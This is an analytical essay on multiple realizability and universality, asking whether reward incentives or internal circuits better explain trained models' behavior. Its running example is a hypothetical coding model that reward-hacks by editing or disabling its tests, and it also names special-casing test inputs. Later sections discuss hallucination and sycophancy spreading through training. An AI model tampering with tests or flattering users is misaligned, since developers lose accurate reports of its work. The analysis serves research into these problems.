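# Multiple realizability, universality, and whether training incentives explain model behavior better than internal mechanisms

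## Two ways to explain what a trained model does

A neural network acquires its behavior through training, an automated process that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on some measure. When a trained model does something its developers did not expect, researchers can explain the behavior in two ways. They can cite what the training rewarded, which is an incentive explanation, or the parts inside the model that produce the behavior, which is a circuit explanation. The field that looks for those parts is called mechanistic interpretability. Which kind of explanation covers more cases depends partly on whether models that were trained under the same rewards and behave alike also work alike inside.

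### A coding model that tampers with its tests

Suppose a developer trains a language model to repair software. Each task gives the model a program with a bug, a description of the bug, and a set of tests, which are short scripts that run the program and check its results. The model can read files, edit them and run commands. When it finishes, the training system runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The developer wants working repairs, but on hard tasks the model learns to edit the tests so that they pass no matter what the program does.

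The developer then repeats the training with the same recipe, and the second model tampers with the same tests about as often, but through a different internal mechanism. The model from run A represents whether a file is a test file. When that representation is active and earlier repairs have failed, a few components raise the probability of editing the file. The model from run B has no representation of test files. It copies the location of the failed line from the error message and rewrites that line. When a test fails, that line is in the test, so rewriting it removes the check.

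Real models show similar behavior, though the two sets of internals are invented. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that developers build such tasks from past bug reports and fixes in public software projects, along with tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Passing the tests only approximates a correct repair, so training can also reinforce behavior that earns the reward without fixing the bug. Researchers call this reward hacking. Known forms include modifying or deleting tests, and Gui also lists writing code that recognizes the test inputs and exiting early with a signal of success.

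### What counts as the training incentive

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Given a task x, a model with weights θ assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible attempt y. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training system samples an attempt, scores it with a reward R, and changes the weights as follows:

θ(new) = θ + η · R(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

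The last factor is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes that attempt more probable. The reward scales the change, so an attempt that scores 1 becomes more likely and an attempt that scores 0 leaves the weights unchanged. The number η sets the step size. The formula doesn't include how an attempt earned its reward, so one that deleted a test receives the same kind of push as one that fixed the bug. Over many thousands of steps, these pushes add up to a disposition.

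Training also involves chance. The computer picks random starting values for the weights, a random order for the tasks, and random attempts from among those the model is likely to produce. A number called the seed fixes all these choices, so running one recipe with two seeds produces two separately trained models. Runs A and B differ only in their seeds.

From here on, "training incentive" means the pattern of outputs that the objective and the training data reward or penalize. In the formula, it is R and the supply of tasks x. It excludes the architecture (the layout of the network, which determines how weights turn a task into probabilities), the initialization (the starting value of θ) and the optimizer (the rule that turns scores into changes of the weights, including η). *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes models as snapshots of a process that data, objectives,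 architectures and optimization dynamics all shape. The training incentive includes only the data and the objectives.

The whole argument depends on this boundary. If the seed counted as part of the incentive, runs A and B would have had different incentives, and we couldn't say that one incentive had led to the same behavior twice. If the architecture and optimizer counted too, incentive explanations would be impossible to refute, because any difference between two models would trace back to something in the "incentive". Under the narrow definition, these explanations can fail. For example, if two architectures train on the same data with the same objective and only one learns to tamper, the incentive does not explain the difference.

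Language models usually go through several stages of training, first on predicting text and later on tasks like the repairs above. Each stage has its own incentive. The weights a stage inherits from the previous one count as its initialization.

### Features, directions and circuits

As a model processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A list of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and researchers look for meaningful structure in that space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in this space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and which causally affects behavior involving that concept.

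The structure is often a direction, φ. If h(x) is the model's activations on input x, the projection φᵀh(x) measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding φ to the activations or subtracting it should change the model's behavior. In run A, the projection onto the test-file direction would be large for a file of tests and close to zero for an ordinary program file. Subtracting the direction should make the tampering rarer. If subtracting it changed nothing, the direction would only correlate with test files and would not qualify as a feature. Barez and colleagues consider treating features as directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn that a direction that steers a behavior, such as refusing a request, may be only one of several places where the model represents that behavior.

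A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Its nodes can be features or parts of the architecture, such as attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Its edges are the routes information takes between nodes. The circuit in run A links the test-file feature and a feature for failed repairs to the components that make an edit more likely. The circuit in run B relies mostly on an attention head that copies file names and line numbers.

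Finding a circuit involves selecting parts of the model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function, but that this description would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. Researchers explain the behavior by altering suspected parts one at a time and seeing what each contributes.

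### Looking back and looking within

Philosophers of science call the two kinds of explanation etiological and constitutive. An etiological explanation gives the causal history of a thing, while a constitutive explanation describes the mechanism underlying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) credits the distinction to Wesley Salmon, who drew it in 1984. When a balloon expands over a heater, the etiological explanation is that the temperature rose, and the constitutive explanation is that the gas molecules move faster and strike the rubber with more force. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on mechanistic explanation, applies the same distinction to memory. One can ask what earlier causes lead children to become able to recall episodes from their lives, or how a person's internal parts encode such an episode.

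An incentive explanation is etiological. The coding model tampers because tampering earned reward during training. A circuit explanation is constitutive, and Kästner and Crook give a real example in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. CLIP is an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words, which made the error easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook distinguish parts like these neurons, which emerged in training, from the architecture that programmers specified beforehand.

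An etiological explanation can be good without describing a mechanism. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer even when the speaker doesn't know how smoke damages a cell, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single salient cause may be enough. So an incentive explanation doesn't have to describe the model's circuits. It does need evidence that the reward made the difference, for example that the model would not have learned to edit the test files if the developer had locked them.

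Biderman and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model did X on input Y and asking why it developed the behavior at all. They think the second question is more scientific, because an account of a training process applies to every model the process produces. But their account would cover much more than rewards, including the order in which abilities form and how data and architecture shape them. An incentive explanation is also etiological, but it includes much less of this detail.

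### Same behavior, same or different parts

Multiple realizability means that relevantly different lower-level structures can produce one higher-level property or function. Mousetraps are a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*. A spring-loaded bar, a sheet of glue and a box with a falling door all catch mice, and they share no mechanism. The entry also separates realizability, which concerns what could produce a function, from realization, which concerns what actually does. For trained models the second is the one to test, since researchers can open up the models and check. (Philosophers have mostly used the idea to argue about whether psychology reduces to brain science.)

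Whether a case meets the definition depends largely on what counts as "relevantly" different. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on multiple realizability gives memory as a candidate, since memory depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Two spring traps that differ only in color would not qualify. Runs A and B qualify if the difference between recognizing a test file and following an error message is relevant.

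Universality is the opposing hypothesis, that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, define its strong form as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models that train in similar ways. In the weak form, models share common principles, but each implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary features and circuits, so those that recur are related rather than identical. The small networks they trained to combine elements of mathematical groups provided evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Barez and colleagues reach a similar verdict for the field as of late 2026, finding that patterns recur across models but that the evidence for identical representations is fragile. The strong form also requires more than a shared incentive. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI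 Safety* (2024) formulates it for models with similar training techniques as well as similar tasks and data.

Whether two models count as the same depends on grain, or how finely a description distinguishes mechanisms. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), for example, two models trained from different random seeds can learn features that point in different directions in the raw activations, but a single rotation of the space aligns them. The models therefore have the same features under a description that ignores rotations, but not under one that records the literal directions.

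Experiments can show both results at once. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then trained on the same final data. Most pairs came to behave alike while their representations stayed measurably different, even after 50,000 further updates on shared data. Yet simple classifiers that read the networks' activations did about equally well on both members of a pair when they had plenty of data. By one measure the insides differed, and by another they were practically equivalent. (The different histories also make this weaker evidence about seeds than a comparison of runs A and B would be, since the earlier data had differed too.)

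The running example has the same ambiguity. "Finds the check that failed and disables it" describes both models, while "detects test files" describes only one. Anyone who claims that a behavior is multiply realized, or that a circuit is universal, therefore has to first state the grain of description and then show that it suits the purpose.

### When lower-level detail stops helping

Multiple realizability interests people because it seems to justify ignoring the lower level. An explanation can be independent of that level in two ways. It has methodological autonomy when researchers can find and test it without studying the lower level, and explanatory autonomy when lower-level detail would not improve it.

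In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) observes that biologists make progress while knowing hardly any fundamental physics, which she calls methodological autonomy. This could just reflect human limits, since nobody can solve the quantum equations for a herd of wildebeest. Robertson looks for a justification in the world itself. She builds on the idea in Woodward's *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) that lower-level facts can be conditionally irrelevant, meaning that they add nothing once the higher-level facts are known. The microscopic state of a gas affects everything the gas does, but once we know the temperature, pressure and volume, most facts about individual molecules don't help us predict how the gas will respond to heating. The higher-level facts "screen off" those details. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees, because some details may still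 matter when others don't. It is also compatible with explaining the higher level in terms of the lower one. In *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, Franklin (2022) argues that nerve signals are autonomous from the motions of individual ions, and that gated channels in the cell membrane explain why.

In the coding case, the developer can train a few models with locked test files and a few without, and discover that rewarding passed tests leads to tampering. This requires no knowledge of circuits, so the incentive explanation has methodological autonomy. But suppose a task produces an error message that points to a line in the program instead of a line in a test. The model from run B will probably rewrite the program, while the model from run A may still look for the test file. Knowing the circuit improves the prediction here, so the incentive explanation lacks full explanatory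 autonomy.

### Circuits realize functions, and incentives select them

Realization is a relation between the organized parts of a system and what the system does as a whole. A mousetrap's spring and bar realize the catching of mice, but not a grain merchant's offer of a prize for the best trap, even if the offer is the reason anyone built it. In the same way, the circuits in runs A and B realize a function, disabling failed checks. The incentive is a fact about which outputs scored well during training. Circuits are not parts of it, and they can keep working after the developer switches off the scoring for good. Discussions of this subject often wrongly conclude that an incentive is multiply realized because it can lead to many different circuits.

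For a finished model, the weights and the input screen off the training incentive. They determine the probability of every output, so learning what the training rewarded adds no information about those probabilities. The incentive still helps to explain why the weights are as they are and what other models trained the same way are likely to do.

If tampering turns out to be multiply realized, that directly supports the functional description "this model disables tests that it cannot pass", which applies to runs A and B whatever their circuits. Supporting the incentive explanation requires a further premise, that the same objective and data would select tampering across other seeds, model sizes and architectures. That premise could be false. In a hypothetical run C, the model leaves the tests alone and writes code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, which earns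 the same reward as tampering. The same incentive can then produce either behavior, and the two behaviors share no function more specific than getting the tests to pass. The incentive would explain why the tests pass in all three runs, but something else would have to explain why only two of the models tamper with them.

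## The case that incentive explanations are more general

Runs A and B tamper with the same tests through different circuits. An explanation that cites the reward covers both runs, but a description of run A's circuit does not explain run B. The argument that incentive explanations are more general starts from this difference and has four steps.

1. One training incentive yields the same behavior across seeds, model sizes and architectures.
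2. The mechanisms that produce the behavior differ from model to model.
3. An explanation that covers all of these models with fewer details is more general than one that covers only some of them.
4. The incentive explanation is therefore autonomous of circuit explanations, in the sense that adding circuit details would not improve it.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about trained models, and experiments can refute them. If step 1 is false, the incentive fails to explain some of the models it should cover, as run C illustrated. If step 2 is false, a single circuit explanation covers as many models as the incentive explanation, so the incentive explanation is no more general. Step 3 is a principle about explanation that philosophers have debated since the 1960s, mostly using minds, money and animals as examples.

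### One function in many kinds of system

In the 1960s many philosophers held that a mental state such as pain is identical to a physical state of the brain. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975, first published in 1967) proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A table describes such an organism by giving the probability of every next state and every movement for each combination of internal state and sensory input. The table identifies the internal states only through these probabilities and leaves open what they physically consist of.

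Putnam argued that the brain-state view requires too much. Its defender has to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain are all in when they feel it, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in. Because the view covers all mental states, one exception defeats it, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that hunger would be one, with different physical-chemical states in mammals and octopuses. Explaining tampering in general with a circuit similarly requires finding one that is present in every model that tampers with its tests, whatever its size and architecture, and absent from models that don't.

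Putnam also gave a reason to expect something like step 2. Similar behavior in two systems is some reason to suspect that they have a similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. This reasoning is for someone who cannot look inside the systems, whereas researchers can look inside models. Putnam conceded that evolution could in principle have converged on one physical basis for pain. The eyes of octopuses and mammals, for example, evolved separately and from different kinds of cells, yet their structures are virtually identical. Training could likewise converge on one circuit for tampering, even if many others would have worked.

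Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from mental states to whole sciences. Suppose economics has a law that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. To reduce this law to physics, one needs physical types P₁ and P₂ and three further laws:

S₁ ⇄ P₁  S₂ ⇄ P₂  P₁ → P₂

Fodor's example was Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, so physics applies to each one. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a check. A physical description that fits them all would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics is very likely to be about the things on that list. The list would also have to include exchanges that could happen but never will, since laws cover those too.

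A list of tampering circuits has the same weakness. "Has the circuit of run A, or the circuit of run B, or ..." may be accurate for every model so far, but it needs a new entry for each new mechanism and doesn't help predict what the next run will do. Fodor added that how well a generalization is confirmed often doesn't depend on whether the events it covers have anything physical in common. The developer relied on this when comparing locked and unlocked tests.

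However, not every true description supports generalizations. Fodor pointed out that many objects have traveled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about them. "Models that trained on editable tests" could be an equally useless category. That depends on whether those models go on to behave alike, which is the claim in step 1.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example that involves predicting an action. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, takes out a phone and presses 9 and then 1. The next digit will almost certainly be another 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Pylyshyn's point was that a physiological account links one way of learning the emergency number to one way of noticing an accident and one series of muscle contractions. There is no limit to the number of other ways, and the account misses the generalization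 that covers them all. (David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim replied that reductions can succeed separately for each kind of system.)

### When is less detail better?

An explanation isn't better just because it covers more cases, but Putnam gave an example in 1975 meant to show why it might be. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) retells it with measurements. A board has a square hole 1 inch wide and a round hole 1 inch across. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through the square hole but not the round one. The dimensions explain this. The peg's sides are shorter than 1 inch, but the diagonal of each face is about 1.33 inches, too long for the round hole. One could also describe every particle in the peg and the board, but Putnam considered that a terrible explanation, if it counts as one at all, because it buries the relevant facts in irrelevant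 ones.

Putnam held that a more general explanation is objectively better because it brings out laws, and finding laws is one of the aims of science. He also endorsed Alan Garfinkel's remark that a good explanation still holds when its assumptions change slightly. The explanation based on dimensions holds however the particles are rearranged, as long as the peg stays rigid and the same size.

Sober objects that science also looks for laws about particles, so the aim of finding laws supports both kinds of explanation. Sober also distinguishes explaining too much from not explaining at all. Chemistry still helps to explain why smokers get cancer, even if different cigarettes contain different carcinogens. This does not challenge step 3, since Sober grants for the sake of argument that the higher-level law is more general. But it makes step 4 harder to establish. Autonomy requires that circuit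 details would not improve the incentive explanation, and a more general explanation can still benefit from more detail.

Putnam seems to have wanted more than generality. Sober cites a footnote in which Putnam claims that psychological states would not be identical to their physical realizations even if only one realization were possible, because identifying the two would explain nothing in psychology. If Putnam is right, part of the case for incentive explanations could survive the discovery of a universal tampering circuit, since the circuit's details might still be irrelevant to why models tamper. But anyone who argues this way has given up the argument from coverage and needs another way to show that the details are irrelevant.

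### Testing whether a detail matters

Such an account has to handle the difference between the peg's color and its particles. The green peg would still have fit if it had been red, or if its particles had been arranged differently without changing its dimensions. Sober notes that this simple test treats the two alike, although the color has nothing to do with the fit and the particles give the peg its size and rigidity.

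Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit distinguish a property that produces an effect from one that ensures that something will produce it. If water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, some particular molecule has struck the glass and broken a bond. The boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the boiling a program explanation. It includes a fact that an account of the one molecule leaves out, which is that the glass would have cracked even if that molecule had missed. An incentive explanation is similar. The reward doesn't edit any files, but if step 1 is true, it makes training very likely to produce some circuit that does. The analogy is loose, because the boiling and the molecular motion occur together, whereas the reward acts before the finished model runs.

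Under Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality, a cause should also be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet tile. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson tile, and "because it was colored" is too general, since it would have ignored a green one. "Because it was red" is proportional. For the coding model, "this seed, with a reward for passing tests that the model could edit" is too specific if other seeds give the same result. "A reward for passing tests" is too general, because a model whose test files are locked can't edit them to earn the reward. "A reward for passing tests that the model could edit" may be proportional. But if runs like C are common, even this is too general, and a proportional cause would have to include whatever distinguishes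 C from A and B.

Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance solves the problem of the green peg. The color is irrelevant whatever else one holds fixed. The particles do matter, but only through the peg's dimensions and rigidity, so they are irrelevant once those are fixed. The idea also gives a test for trained models. Let E be how often a model tampers on a fixed set of hard tasks with editable tests. Let X be the training incentive, and let Y be something else that might matter, such as the seed, the size or the architecture. Y is conditionally irrelevant if some changes to X change E and if, for every value x of the incentive,

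P(E | do(X = x), do(Y = y)) = P(E | do(X = x)) for all y compatible with x

Here "do" means that an experimenter sets the value instead of observing it. Suppose a developer trains twenty models with editable tests and twenty with locked ones, mixing seeds, sizes and architectures in both groups, and then gives all forty the same tasks with editable tests. If models in the first group tamper with the tests on 28 to 33 percent of the tasks and models in the second on 0 to 2 percent, the incentive accounts for nearly all the variation. If models in the first group range from 0 to 60 percent, something in Y matters a great deal. Most real results will probably fall in between, so the test measures how irrelevant Y is.

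When Y is the circuit itself, "compatible with x" should cover only the circuits that training under this incentive would actually produce. The defensible claim is that it doesn't matter which of those circuits a model ends up with. The claim can't extend to every possible circuit, because subtracting run A's test-file feature makes the tampering rarer even though the incentive hasn't changed.

### Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio

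A training incentive is part of a model's history, unlike a peg's dimensions or a tile's redness, which are properties of the object itself. Incentive explanations are most similar to explanations in which selection favored an outcome. The best-known example concerns the ratio of males to females.

Seger and Stubblefield's *Models of sex ratio evolution* reports that most species with separate sexes produce roughly equal numbers of each, whatever mechanism determines sex. In mammals, sex depends on whether the father passes on an X or a Y chromosome, and in many turtles it depends on the temperature of the nest. R. A. Fisher gave the classic explanation for the equal ratio in 1930. Hamilton's *Extraordinary sex ratios* (1967) set it out in six steps and emphasized that it holds regardless of how sex is determined.

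Suppose a generation of 400 males and 600 females has 1,200 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has 1,200/400 = 3 offspring and the average female has 1,200/600 = 2. Parents who had mostly sons therefore have more grandchildren than parents who had mostly daughters. If the tendency to have sons is heritable, it spreads, and males become more common. As the numbers approach 500 of each, both averages approach 2.4 and the advantage disappears. The same reasoning works in reverse when males are the majority, so equal numbers are the equilibrium.

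The explanation of equal sex ratios became more general as it lost detail. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* traces it back to Darwin, whose 1871 version assumed monogamy. If every individual has at most one partner, some members of the more common sex go without. This account had trouble with polygamous species that have equal numbers of males and females. In 1884 Carl Düsing compared only the average number of offspring per male and per female. If m males and f females have N offspring between them, these averages are N/m and N/f, even if a few males father most of the offspring. Düsing's version didn't need to assume monogamy, so it also covered polygamous species.

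Fisher also considered what sons and daughters cost to raise. Suppose each mother has resources T and spends a share p of them on sons. If a son costs cₘ and a daughter costs c_f, she has pT/cₘ sons and (1 − p)T/c_f daughters. If each son gives her bₘ grandchildren on average and each daughter gives her b_f, her total is

bₘ · pT/cₘ + b_f · (1 − p)T/c_f

A mother who spends a different share, p*, does better exactly when

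(bₘ/cₘ − b_f/c_f)(p* − p) > 0

Once the two ratios in the first bracket are equal, no change of share can help her. Since bₘ = N/m and b_f = N/f, this happens when m · cₘ = f · c_f, or equivalently

m/f = c_f/cₘ

At equilibrium, then, parents as a group invest as much in sons as in daughters. If raising a daughter takes 1.2 times the resources of raising a son, there will be 1.2 males for every female when parental care ends. The explanation therefore identifies one factor that would change the outcome, the relative resources each sex requires, and several that would not, including the starting ratio and usually the mechanism of sex determination. A good incentive explanation of a trained model would likewise identify which factors would change its behavior and which would not.

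Sober introduced the term "equilibrium explanation" for such cases in 1983. On his view, a causal explanation would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to the present one. Fisher's argument instead shows that the result would have occurred "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired" (quoted in Skow 2017, *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*). *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has been sitting in an office for hours, so its temperature when it was poured no longer makes a difference.

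Philosophers disagree about whether these explanations are causal. Skow thinks the sex ratio does have a cause, which is that past populations were never all male or all female. This cause is better proportioned to the effect than the exact ratio in the year 1000. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many models of optimal traits explain without accurately representing the causes at all. The argument for incentive explanations doesn't depend on which view is right, because on either one the explanation leaves out the exact path the population took.

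In training, the reward corresponds to reproductive success in Fisher's case, and the random attempts supply the variation. Two seeds are like two populations that started from different ratios. Fisher's argument is so powerful because selection pushes toward a single equilibrium from nearly every starting point. If ratios of 1:1 and 3:1 were both stable, the ratio a population reached would depend on its history, and selection pressures alone would no longer explain it. The coding reward may well have several stable outcomes, since tampering with tests and recognizing their inputs both earn a 1. Step 1 holds only if one behavior is easier to reach or more reliably rewarded than its competitors, and training continues long enough to get there.

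Mechanisms can also matter in Fisher's own case. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so a version that made a father's offspring all male could spread even when males were already common. Seger and Stubblefield describe a large body of later work on cases that Fisher's simple account doesn't fit. That work mostly extends the principle, but often by adding biology that it had left out.

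### Why different mechanisms share a function

Steps 1 and 2 are slightly odd together, because if the circuits in two models have little in common, it looks like a coincidence that the models behave alike. The philosophers Alex Rosenberg and David Papineau explain the similar puzzle in biology by arguing that selection acts on effects, whatever structure produces them. Insect and bat wings have very different anatomies, but natural selection favored both because they keep the animal in the air. Selection doesn't favor one structure over another when both have the same effect on survival and reproduction, so different lineages can keep different structures that perform the same function. Papineau extends the point to learning and deliberate design, which also keep things for what they do.

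The mathematics of training shows exactly what the reward ignores. If task x comes up with frequency q(x), a model's expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ q(x) · p(y | x) · R(x, y)

where the sum runs over all tasks and all possible attempts. The weights θ affect this quantity only through p(y | x), the probabilities of the attempts. Two models that assign the same probabilities on the training tasks have the same expected reward, whatever circuits they use. Tasks that never come up have q(x) = 0 and add nothing to the sum, so the reward doesn't stop the two models from behaving differently on them.

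This makes it unsurprising that one incentive could produce the same behavior through different circuits, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuits will differ. A selection process that ignores structure may still produce the same structure every time, as the octopus's eye suggests. And only the reward ignores structure, because the size and direction of each update also depend on ∇ log p(y | x), which depends on the current weights. Training may therefore favor circuits that are easy to build from what the model already has, and runs that start from similar weights could end up with similar circuits. Step 2 therefore needs evidence from inside the models.

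Multiple realizability may not always favor the higher level. Sober observes that Rosenberg argued it leads to a kind of reductionism, both about fitness and about the relation between classical genetics and molecular biology.

### Similar views about neural networks

Blake Richards and colleagues applied this way of thinking to neural networks in 2019. They proposed that neuroscientists should explain the brain the way researchers often explain artificial networks, in terms of three things that people design: the objective, the learning rule and the architecture. Training produces the weights, and what individual units compute may have no short description even when these three do. This prominent defense of explaining a network by what shaped it supports step 1 only in part, because the learning rule and the architecture are not part of the training incentive. An approach that treats all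 three as essential gives no reason to expect the same behavior from a different architecture trained on the same objective.

Some writers on AI safety now say that neural computations are multiply realizable, meaning that a network can represent a concept or carry out a behavior through many different internal patterns. They conclude that this limits what safety researchers can achieve by tracing internal causes. This is a version of step 2. If true, it would make circuit explanations less general, but it does not support step 1.

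In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) regard deep networks as the most plausible artificial realizations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. They accept much of what Putnam and Fodor said about such functions but reject the conclusion that researchers can ignore the mechanisms that implement them.

### From generality to autonomy

Putnam had a further argument for the independence of higher-level explanations, which Lugg quotes in a comment on an earlier version of the peg example from 1973. Putnam argued that one can deduce that the peg and the board are rigid from their microscopic structure, but one cannot deduce that capitalist relations of production exist from the microscopic structure of the brain and nervous system. Deducing the laws of economics would take extra assumptions that are accidental from the point of view of the lower-level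 science.

The training incentive is accidental to a circuit in this same way. A complete description of run A's weights doesn't settle whether the developer rewarded passing tests or editing test files, since either reward could have produced them. An incentive explanation thus contains information that no circuit explanation of the finished model includes, however detailed. This is a strong point in its favor, even if every tampering model turns out to have the same circuit. But it doesn't show that the incentive explanation would gain nothing from the circuit.

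McGrath and Russin think that people confuse two kinds of autonomy here. Ontological autonomy means that the kinds of things a higher-level science studies are not identical to any lower-level kinds, and they agree that multiple realizability supports it. They criticize a strong form of methodological autonomy, which says that researchers must, and not merely can, study the higher level independently. This doesn't follow from ontological autonomy. The developer who compares locked and editable tests doesn't need to study circuits, but might still learn something from them.

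Their example is chess. People can play it with plastic pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so a pawn doesn't have to be any particular kind of object. Someone who already knows the rules can ignore the pieces' physical properties. But if someone has to work out the rules by watching, it helps to notice that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move the same way. This clue is useful even though coconuts might not have provided it.

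Developers often write a reward without realizing which outputs it favors. If nobody had noticed that the test files were editable, the test-file feature in run A might have been the first evidence of the real incentive.

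## What an incentive explanation predicts when it is made exact

Some rewards are simple enough that one can calculate which outputs they favor without looking inside a model. These calculations are the most favorable cases for incentive explanations, since they don't refer to circuits. But each calculation also requires some fact about the model that the reward doesn't provide.

### Why a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance

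Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces much of it to how people grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a question asks when a minor bridge opened, and the model's best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements.

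Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that charges for errors. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p > t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. The guess about the bridge now loses 2.6 points on average, while an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right gains 0.2.

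This holds for any model, whatever its circuits, so it has the generality that the four-step argument claims for incentive explanations. But predicting what a particular model will do also requires knowing how well it can distinguish the questions it is likely to get right from the ones it isn't. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right on 600 questions in a test and a 30 percent chance on the other 400, and t is 0.5, so that an error loses 1 point. If the model can distinguish the two groups, it does best to answer only the 600, and it makes about 60 errors. If it can't, it has to treat every question as having a 66 percent chance of a right answer, so it does best to answer all 1,000 and makes about 340 errors. The same rule can therefore favor very different amounts of hallucination in two models that have the same chance of being right on each question.

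The calculation also identifies the policy that scores best, but training may not find that policy. Much of the criticism in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concerns public benchmarks, on which developers compete. A benchmark is part of the training incentive only if the developer trains the model on tasks graded the same way. If the developer only uses the benchmark to pick the highest-scoring version for release, it doesn't affect the weight updates.

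In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues analyze errors that arise while a model is learning to predict text, before anyone grades its answers. Birthdays follow no pattern that would let a model work out one it hasn't memorized. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. Their bound assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true, but it doesn't assume a particular architecture. Learning to predict text tends to produce calibration, and later training can damage it.

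### How a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

The hallucination argument compares finished policies and leaves out the training that leads to them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) tracks how behavior changes from one update to the next, using an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution.

A trait, in their sense, is any property that one can score for a prompt and the model's answer to it. Let s be the score, for example 1 if an answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over the answers the model gives. The weighting ω is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, so an answer that becomes 20 percent more likely has ω = 1.2. The change in the trait level is then

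ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The first term, selection, is the covariance between the weighting and the trait. It is positive when answers with the trait gain probability and the others lose it. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for a property of the text, because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may be nonzero for a property of the activations, because training can change the direction in which a model represents something.

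Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the other half don't and receive 0.4. A simple selection step multiplies each answer's probability by ω, its reward divided by the overall average of 0.5, so ω averages 1.2 for flattering answers and 0.8 for the rest. If s is 1 for flattering answers and 0 for the rest, the average of ω · s is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the average of ω times the average of s is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The covariance is the difference, 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 60 percent. A second step raises it to about 69 percent.

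The grader in this example may not reward flattery itself, and perhaps the flattering answers also contained better explanations. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that rises or falls through such a correlation a hitchhiker, and compare it to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared in silver foxes when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred them only for tameness.

If none of the answers are flattering, s is 0 for all of them. The covariance of ω with a constant is zero, so flattery stays at zero no matter how highly the grader would have rewarded it. If 1 percent of the answers are flattering, the same rewards bring flattery above 50 percent in 12 steps. The starting level is a property of the model. The figures 0.6 and 0.4 are too, though less obviously, because they are averages over the answers this model tends to give. Another model's flattering answers might contain more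 mistakes and earn an average of only 0.3 from the same grader, in which case flattery would decline.

A real language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "absent" in practice means too rare to come up in training. In one of the training runs described below, which used 12,800 responses, a behavior with a probability of one in a million would have had about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all. Updates on other responses could still make the behavior more likely, because all responses depend on the same weights, but the reward alone doesn't determine by how much.

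#### Tests on a table and on small models

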